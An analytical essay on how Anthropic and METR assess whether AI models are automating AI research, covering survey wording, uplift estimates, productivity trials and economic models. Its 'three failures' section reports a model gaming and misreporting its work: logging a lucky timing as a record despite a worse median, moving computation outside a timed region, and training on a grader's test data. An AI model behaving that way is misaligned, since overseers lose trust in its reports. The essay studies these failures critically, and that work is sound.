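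For Mythos Preview, the survey was again supporting evidence. Anthropic based its determination mainly on its extensive use of the model in daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The company found the survey consistent with that judgment, and also with AI not being on track to make two years of progress in one. The survey alone is not enough to support the second conclusion, and Anthropic also argued that such an acceleration would require either abilities broad enough to replace many senior staff or extreme specialised abilities that employees would readily notice.

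The uplift estimates, by contrast, gained a new use. Anthropic combined the 4× figure with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that the model was making overall progress less than twice as fast. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40×. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of output and doubling it takes 40 times the output, four times the output makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

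That result depends heavily on the assumed relationship between labour and progress. In Cotra's square-root model, four times the labour could be enough to double progress. A survey answer of 4× can therefore be far below the doubled-progress threshold or right at it, depending on that relationship, which respondents weren't asked about.

Anthropic did not need to reassess the threshold for every release. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not extend capabilities beyond those of Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 did, so Anthropic reassessed the threshold in June. It based its decision on the grounds that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress and that no model was close to replacing its researchers. For the second ground, it cited daily use and examples of failures from a sample of 886 uses, not a count of staff opinions. Anthropic gave the same two grounds for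 Mythos 5.1.

In July, the Opus 5 system card's assessment of AI research contained no survey on replacement. Anthropic still used "direct productivity estimates" in its internal measures of acceleration, alongside data on how much staff used the models and how much work they produced. The company published little of this, citing competition, but concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully without doubling the pace of progress. Most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work, with much less in research judgment.

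## How wording, answer options and follow-up shape survey results

Anthropic relied mainly on 16 people's answers to one survey question when it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats the survey's results and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and an account of its follow-up with participants for a review of the report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the risk was very low, but the survey provided little evidence of this.

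METR published two versions of the review in May 2026. The original covers the report as Anthropic first released it, and the updated version leaves out two issues that METR expected Anthropic to correct. METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

| Issue with the survey | METR's rating | In the updated review |
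|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every chance below 50% | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | No, correction expected |
| The title, opening line and table label could steer answers | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers | Minor | Yes |
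| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic's summary left out the word "modest" | Minor | No, correction expected |

METR rated no issue as critical, the grade it uses for issues severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have used that grade if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied more. The outside evidence was METR's own test results and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A company deciding whether to release a model can't draw on months of public use, so the same survey would deserve a harsher rating if used for that decision.

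### An answer scale with nothing finer below 50%

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 2% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher had to choose the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 45%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though a 45% chance doesn't rule out replacement. The count would change if one person's estimate rose from 48% to 52%, but not if it rose from 2% to 45%.

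Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already called this the wrong question. To rule out a threshold, a company has to show that crossing it is very unlikely, and he doubted that the first model to cross would get many answers above 50%. He also argued that a model with a 10% chance of having crossed already belongs at the higher safety level. Strictly, a 10% chance means only that the company can't rule out the threshold. But Anthropic wanted to use the survey to rule it out, and the lowest answer option covered both a 10% chance and a negligible one.

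Anthropic's summary in the system card made the survey answers sound firmer than they were. It reports that none of the 16 respondents "believed the model could be made into" a replacement, which reads as though all 16 believed it couldn't. Most had said only that it was less likely than not.

### What staff read before they answered

Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was its name for the next level of safeguards, and in this survey it meant crossing the entry-level researcher threshold. In bold at the top, Anthropic told staff that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in" ASL-4. The question about replacement was in a table where Anthropic asked for abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

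METR didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for, but thought the title and opening line might make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out the threshold. This effect is uncertain because the opening line mentions both outcomes, and an employee who thinks the company's safeguards are too weak might be inclined to give the opposite answer. The table label is more clearly biased toward ruling out the threshold, because it gives the answer the company expects and draws attention to what the model lacks.

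Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) studied this kind of influence in another setting. In *What is sexual harassment?*, they presented the same survey as the work of either a feminist organisation fighting harassment or a neutral research institute, and found that the presentation affected the answers. They describe three ways this can happen: people try to help by giving the answers that seem most useful, use the presentation to interpret ambiguous questions, and more easily remember events that fit the topic.

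All three could apply to Anthropic's form. An engineer who wants to help might concentrate on listing missing abilities, since the label is worded as a request for them. If she is unsure what a "drop-in replacement" has to do, she may infer a very demanding standard from the reference to ASL-4. And after reading about abilities the model lacks, she may recall last week's failed run before last week's successes. The size of the effect at Anthropic is unknown, because forecasting what a model could do is a different task from reporting one's experiences.

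### The five follow-ups

Anthropic contacted the five people who had chosen the higher answers because several of them had given other answers that seemed surprising given that choice. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very little uplift. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

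Checking odd answers is sensible, but the way Anthropic did it could bias the result in two ways. First, employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, as METR noted. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason to think the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of them.

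The second bias arises even if every conversation is neutral. Suppose that four of 16 people think the model can do the job, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the four answers no and three of the other 12 answer yes, so the first count is six. If the company follows up only with those six and clears up every misunderstanding, three switch to no, leaving a count of three. The company never talks to the person who wrongly answered no, so that error remains. In this example, the follow-up brings the count closer to the truth but turns an overestimate into an underestimate. Following up with all 16 people would have given the correct count of four.

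Anthropic's finding suggests this may have happened. If some people had an easier threshold in mind, others may have had a harder one, and they would be among the 11 people nobody called. One-sided follow-up may also explain why Anthropic expected talking to the Mythos Preview respondents to lower those numbers too. If Anthropic clarified both high and low answers, it would be much harder to predict whether the numbers would rise or fall.

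One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as negative. The *Risk Report* then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined. METR considered that inaccurate and proposed reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer the question. Anthropic may have been right about what the person meant, but readers need to know that the company inferred the sixteenth answer.

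METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report. It also expected the company to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked about modest improvements to scaffolding and tools and the report left that word out. Someone who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher after a major engineering effort, but not after a modest one, would have answered "unlikely". The report's wording makes that answer look like doubt that any improvements achievable in three months would be enough.

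### What zero of 16 can establish

If the 16 people were randomly chosen from a much larger staff, zero yes answers would be compatible with up to about 17% of that staff saying yes (a one-sided 95% bound, calculated as for the earlier surveys, since 0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). That bound depends heavily on the follow-up conversations with five people. Counting the person who never answered directly as a yes raises it to about 26%. Using the first answers, when five of the 16 said yes, raises it to about 55%, which means a majority of the staff could have said yes.

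METR recommended a larger sample. If nobody answered yes, a random sample of 59 people would lower the upper bound on the share of employees who would say yes to 5%, and a sample of 299 would lower it to 1%. However, that share doesn't establish whether the model can do the job. If everyone at the company believed there was a 45% chance that it could, a survey with Anthropic's answer scale would find no yes answers, whether it asked 16 people or 1,600.

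More respondents also add less information about the model than their number suggests, because colleagues tend to use the same tools and hear the same stories about what the model got right or wrong. If none of them has tried an unusually good scaffold, all of them may underestimate the model together. When the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, n people provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

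n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 16 people provide as much information as four independent ones, and 1,000 people provide as much as just under five. The 0.2 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among Anthropic's staff. But at any correlation well above zero, Anthropic would soon learn more from a few people with different experience of the model than from many more with the same experience. Three engineers who had worked with the experimental scaffold from the kernel task might tell it more than 30 who hadn't. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone who gave an opinion had known about that scaffold, but nothing in the system card indicates whether they did.

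### A better questionnaire

The form below keeps the subject of Anthropic's survey but changes how staff are asked about it. The title could be "Claude Opus 4.6 and your research work". In the introduction, respondents would be asked for accurate answers, whether high or low, and told that an outside interviewer will keep their names from the company.

1. Which versions of the model have you used for your own work, with which tools, and for about how many hours?
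2. Think of a junior researcher on your team who works remotely and joined six months ago. They run projects lasting several weeks, with two hours of guidance a week from a senior colleague. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the model could do all of this person's work today, with the same guidance and the tools that all staff now have?
3. What is the chance that it could do so by May 1, 2026, if five engineers worked full-time on its tools until then?
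4. Suppose the whole company uses the model for a year while people still choose the research direction. What is the chance that AI capabilities would improve at least twice as fast as without any AI assistance?
5. What evidence would most raise your estimates, and what would most lower them?

Letting respondents give their own percentage follows one of METR's suggestions. METR also suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which would have been a large improvement, but a percentage also separates someone at 5% from someone at 40%. People are generally willing to give such numbers, even on uncomfortable subjects. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, a study from India, 85–90% of respondents whose questions were worded in terms of dying gave an answer. A researcher's 3% shouldn't count as a precise measurement, and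 METR's earlier trial of developer speed made it doubt that staff are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work. Still, it matters whether the answers cluster near zero or near 40%. The form should also have a "don't know" option so that nobody has to interpret a blank as a no.

The time limits in the second and third questions separate what the model can do now from what it might do after more engineering. Anthropic's answer options put both on one scale, from "already" through "likely" to "unlikely". Asking about several dates also lets researchers check whether answers are consistent. In the Indian study, the average stated chance of surviving fell from 64% over one year to 58% over five and 50% over ten, as it should. The chance that the model can do a job should not be lower in May, with better tools, than it is today. Anyone who gives a lower chance for May has probably misread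 a question, and the check can find such mistakes in low answers as well as high ones.

Anthropic found in its follow-ups that respondents had different thresholds in mind, which is the best argument for describing the job in detail. The questions ask about each person's own team because employees know that work best. This wording also makes clear on whose behalf they are answering, which may affect their answers. According to *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation*, scientists may answer the same questions differently when an invitation asks them to represent their profession instead of themselves. Junior jobs differ between teams, so a company combining their answers should report them by field. An average would hide the fact that a model has not automated entry-level research if it can replace junior data engineers but not junior experimenters.

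"Modest" improvements could mean a few better prompts or a quarter's work by a whole team, so the third question states the effort. Five engineers is an arbitrary figure, and the company should replace it with the effort it actually plans to commit. Small differences in wording can accompany large differences in answers. *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines* compares two series of polls on whether people would get vaccinated. YouGov asked neutrally about "a coronavirus vaccine", while Morning Consult asked about one "that protects from the coronavirus". YouGov's figures were consistently 9–18% lower, although the pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people.

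The fourth question covers acceleration without replacement, which METR thought Anthropic's overall argument had missed. Asking about both replacement and acceleration creates a different problem, because thoughts prompted by one question carry over to the next. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* distinguishes cases where this makes the answers more alike from cases where it makes them more different. Someone who has just put replacement at 1% may feel obliged to give acceleration a low number too. Half the staff could therefore get the fourth question first. With 16 people, each group would have only eight, too few to measure the effect of the order, but the order wouldn't bias everyone's answers in the same direction.

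*Study Title-Based Framing Effects on Reports of Sexual Violence* (Anderson, Namie and colleagues, 2022), a study of college students, supports the plain title. It examined whether a study's title affects what participants report, but left open whether some of the difference between titles came from people holding back reports when the title named another subject. Other evidence on framing is weaker. The Indian survey randomly asked people about their chance of living or of dying, and it cites earlier studies of that contrast, some of which found no significant effect and others a small one. METR's rating of "minor" therefore seems about right. A neutral title also can't hide the stakes from people who work at an AI company and know what a capability determination is. The fifth question probably helps more, because it asks for evidence in both directions instead of asking for missing abilities.

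Confidentiality matters more if staff think that a high estimate will annoy their managers or delay a release. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* reports that, on other sensitive subjects, extra assurances of confidentiality have reduced misreporting and explicitly asking for accurate information has improved answers. The form's introduction does both. But full anonymity would make follow-up impossible, and in a group of 16 a comment about one's own project may identify its writer. An outside interviewer who holds the names and passes on only the answers, with identifying details removed, would allow follow-up and make comments harder to trace.

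With only 16 respondents, that interviewer can call all of them, and at 20 minutes each the calls would take less than six hours. The interviewer should use the same script each time and ask each person to explain their estimate, without hinting at which answers the company finds surprising. The company should then publish the first and final answers side by side, with a short reason for every change and a separate count of people who did not answer. If the estimates fall after the calls, readers can see whether people corrected a misunderstanding or just became more cautious about saying yes.

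## How well researchers estimate their own speedup

People may not know how much AI speeds them up, so their answers to even a well-worded questionnaire may be wrong. To check their estimates, researchers have to time the same kind of work with and without AI, then ask the people who did it how much faster AI made them. In 2026, METR knew of only one study that had timed and asked the same people, its own trial from early 2025.

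### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant.

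Because developers described each task before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into two.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. In terms of speed, the developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but the actual figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

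The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take long than at judging how AI affected their speed. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The effect of AI is harder to notice because nobody does the same task both with and without it. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Some found this less effortful, which may be easy to mistake for being faster.

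The slowdown result is out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. METR also found evidence that the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them had contributed to the slowdown. The developers' overestimate of their speedup is more relevant to staff surveys, but staff may not overestimate by the same amount. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, whereas many Anthropic employees use Claude Code every day, and nobody has repeated METR's comparison of estimated and measured speedup with people who use AI that much. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated by the same factor when they reported an uplift of about 4× for Mythos Preview, the true figure would have been about 2.7×.

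### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

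Many developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks for this reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, which METR had made more likely by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

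Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, a perfectly run trial will show that AI saves 5% of her time, although it saves 66% over all ten tasks.

METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. This assumes that the tasks developers withheld were the ones on which AI would have helped most, and the first trial is a reason not to assume that developers can identify those tasks correctly. But they are unlikely to be wrong about a gap as wide as 2 hours versus 20. Time records also became less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, though METR thought this problem was less severe than the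 missing tasks and developers.

As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes it harder to compare aided and unaided work. METR considered paying more for short, intensive experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Its pilot with the fine-tuning script avoided the recruitment problem by giving AI to both groups, but therefore had no unaided work for comparison. METR has also investigated whether it could estimate an upper limit on productivity gains without an experiment, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff.

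### Speed, value and output

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One asked how many months it would take, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

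Speed can rise more than value because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Repeating that week without AI would take 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so this person can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times. But without AI nobody would have built the website, and it may add little to the project. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees answered this way, by estimating how long the tasks they now do with AI would take by hand. According to METR, Anthropic's 4× figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people, but a large sample doesn't correct the error if respondents misread the question in the same way.

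METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a bias that others still have. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

All of these figures are uncertain because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

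Respondents' answers were broadly consistent, but that is weak evidence that they were accurate. The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times. The developers in METR's first trial believed something similar at the time, but AI was slowing them down. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

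Output, such as lines of code or pull requests, is easier to count than value but can be even more misleading. In the 2025 trial, developers with access to AI wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take, although the tasks took them longer. Extra output can also create work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the company Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster.

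Counting finished work doesn't fully solve this. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studies a US export-control directive that cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1, 2026. It compares the share of pull requests that Fable 5 users got accepted before, during and after the suspension with the share for developers who had never used the model. The strongest model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on a programming benchmark, but developers did not finish more work with the higher-scoring model, according to the paper. Acceptance also depends on reviewers, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Developers still had a strong model during that time, so the comparison can't show what they would have done without AI.

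### From merged code to a faster researcher

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much faster this made the average researcher. He defines an uplift of X as the benefit of having every researcher do everything X times as fast. This benefit is larger than that of having X times as many researchers, because the additional researchers would have to coordinate.

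Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs together:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is code, N is all other work and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the guesses he collected. If AI helps only with coding and N stays the same, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

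This formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa therefore also uses a more general one, in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If g is the speedup per hour of coding, researcher uplift U and the growth in code M are

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The first three result columns in the table are Kwa's. The last applies the same formulas to a smaller increase in useful code, for reasons given below.

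| Ease of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup per hour, if code grew 8× | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if code grew 8× | Uplift if useful code grew 2.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× | 1.78× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× | 1.63× |
| 2 (easy) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× | 1.50× |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up. They would then need a very large speedup per hour to produce eight times the code, and could spend the saved time on other work. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speedup. The uplift is near 2.8 in both cases. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to e² (about 7.4).

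The substitution assumption therefore matters little, but the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before matters a lot. AI may use more lines for the same function. In the 2025 trial, the ten developers who did both kinds of task added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Researchers also now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

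Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as long, and that about half of what remains after correcting for length might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, and every uplift in the last column is below 2. Kwa considers such large corrections unlikely, because code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and he thinks later models were not much wordier. He also assumed no speedup outside coding, and even a 1.3-times speedup there would raise his estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. After allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, he settles on about 2.5. Rush's objection to relying so heavily on one metric still seems right, since only Anthropic could check the length and usefulness of its code.

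Kwa converts researcher uplift into research speed using a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Without extra computing power, doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's uplift figure of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration by the end of that period. She asks how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to produce that result.

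Cotra separates algorithms from training compute and assumes that AI speeds up only algorithms. If algorithms provided half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

In her square-root model, which gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, that takes an uplift of 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's weights, it would take about 3.5 to 7 times.

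The result could be very different if labour and computing power were harder to substitute for each other. AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of general formula as Kwa, but applies it to labour and computing power. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, ten times the labour would make algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour could at most double their pace. In that case, no uplift could produce the acceleration Cotra is trying to explain. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, the constraint can't be that tight.

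Cotra's final figure of about 10 times adjusts for several months of faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner. Uncertainty in the starting estimate alone puts a wide range around that figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The table squares the speedup in algorithms for each of these values, assuming that algorithms provided half of the earlier growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas.

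| Overall pace of progress | Required speedup in algorithms | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 2.9× | 4.8× | 23× |

Kwa's uplift of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's 10. He used data from spring 2026 and she wrote in November, when staff had stronger models, which could explain part of the gap. In Kwa's simplest model, though, an uplift of 10 from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. An uplift that large is easier to believe if AI also speeds up work such as choosing and interpreting experiments.

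### The match with staff reports

Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. The match would be good evidence if the two figures measured the same thing and came from independent sources.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Cotra's 10 refers to researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. An employee who reports a speedup of 12 times may be describing only the tasks she now gives to AI. In METR's survey, the median speedup was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median gain in value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, 12 times the speed would mean about 6 to 8 times the value, and correcting for an overestimate like the one in the 2025 trial would lower that to about 4 or 5. These corrections are only illustrative, but they show how a close match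 could come from two errors of similar size.

The sources also overlap. According to Lorica, METR's evidence included Anthropic's employee surveys and interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff. If employees' impressions helped persuade METR that AI caused most of the acceleration, Cotra's starting point already reflects some of the beliefs that the 12 times figure appears to confirm. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers can't tell how much it relied on those impressions.

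The two estimates also cover different periods. Staff described their uplift from the newest internal models, while METR measured progress over the previous year, when people did much of the work with weaker models. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4 times. If progress had already doubled by then, that doubling would have taken far less uplift than Cotra's calculation suggests.

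Even if the figure of 12 times were accurate, it would not settle whether the pace of progress had doubled. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make research almost four times as fast. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, which implies that 12 times the labour would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

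## Qualitative judgment by staff and evaluators

An uplift estimate measures how much people gain from a model, but not its remaining weaknesses. To judge what it gets wrong, Anthropic has relied on the impressions of people who use its models every day, lists of the models' mistakes, criticism from an internal review team and, since September 2026, ratings by Claude itself. This evidence can cover parts of a researcher's job that automatically graded tests leave out, such as running a project for weeks or choosing what to work on.

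### Impressions from daily work

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 would not show the "broad, coherent, collaborative problem-solving skills" of a remote research engineer, even with the same information and access. It had already made this judgment about Opus 4.5. The description fits the job much better than a kernel speedup does, but it has no scale, so readers can't tell from it whether Opus 4.6 came closer than Opus 4.5.

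In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. This judgment came from one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked with employees and observed how research was going. Anthropic said its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others because the model did so well on any task defined well enough to be a formal test. The officer, who supplied the main evidence, is also one of the two people who make the determination. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers and noted that METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

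First impressions can also be too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major independent research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller or different than staff had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that its focus on positive claims could bias this check. As with the survey follow-ups, correcting only the high claims can lower the overall impression but not raise it.

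Anthropic collects expert opinion more strictly in biology. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview's help with weapons development on a written scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant specific advice that saves an expert meaningful time and 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of the lower level of biological capability, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as the sign of the higher level. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. These ratings are also opinions, but the thresholds make clear which ratings would have changed the result. Anthropic had suggested in February that its assessments of AI research might come to depend more on expert judgment, as its biology assessments already did. It did not provide a comparable scale for the officer's judgment in April.

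### Three failures of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic explained the officer's judgment with three published examples of the model failing at real work. These failures are weaker evidence that the model hasn't reached a threshold if a better scaffold would have prevented them, since staff can improve a scaffold within weeks.

In the first example, an employee asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to another kind of AI chip. The employee found four factual errors and twice asked the model to check its facts, but errors remained. A requested "triple-check" turned up four more bugs, including a function the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

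Better tools could fix part of this. A program could check that every function in the tutorial exists, and a clearer display could distinguish the target from the progress. But the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant because the company's production models used a different method. The model had read the code without checking which method was in use. A scaffold can supply that fact only if someone realises that the model needs it, and realising this is part of a researcher's job.

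The second failure looks much easier to prevent. An employee asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model correctly answered yes, but gave a poor explanation of why the code avoided this. It then reversed its answer, citing outdated documentation from memory. It sent two messages only when the employee asked for a test, and the API accepted them. A scaffold that made the model run quick tests before answering would have settled the question at once. This would help less in research, where a test can take days of computing time and someone has to decide which doubts are worth testing.

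The third example concerns honesty about results. After optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The supposed record was about two standard deviations better than usual. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of at least one result that lucky in 160 runs is

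1 − 0.9772^160 ≈ 0.975

A scaffold that fixed the number of runs and reported the median would have prevented the false record, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to optimize the measured result instead of making a real improvement. The model had identified the result as luck in its notes. In one of Anthropic's own speed tests, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In another test, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Of the three failures, this looks the hardest to fix with a scaffold alone, because blocking one such trick doesn't prevent others.

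Anthropic did not expect better elicitation or more persistent feedback to resolve these problems in general, and several full-time employees had been working on them for months. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account of the next model, gives this view some support. It reports that the company identified six recurring patterns of failure, including skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These two resemble what went wrong in the first two examples. The weaknesses had survived one change of model, but the two accounts were only two months apart, so they are not evidence that the weaknesses are permanent.

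### How much weight the examples deserve

Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports of problems for cases that were representative and easy to share, and people then vetted what it found. Such a search can't show how often the model fails. If staff ran 100,000 sessions, the company could publish the same three failures whether 100 sessions had gone badly wrong or 10,000 had.

The examples also lack a comparison group. Junior researchers misread dashboards and report lucky measurements too, and nobody searched their work for similar mistakes. Anthropic wanted to show that the model falls short of its researchers, so the researchers' rate of such mistakes matters as much as the model's.

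The 886 uses that Anthropic sampled for Mythos 5 are a better starting point. If a company sampled that many sessions at random and found serious failures in 5% of them, the margin of error would be only about 1.4 percentage points. It could then have reviewers grade similar work by junior staff without knowing who or what produced it.

Even selected failures deserve some weight. A mistake that a competent researcher would almost never make is evidence that the model lacks something the job requires, particularly if it recurs after correction, as the errors in the tutorial did. Anthropic's examples carry more weight because an outside partner reported similar weaknesses. The partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. The model found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and the partner estimated that this would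 take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. However, the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth.

The partner's description is more useful than the score of four out of five because it identifies what to look for in a longer project. It is also consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which staff listed managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and verification among the model's main weaknesses.

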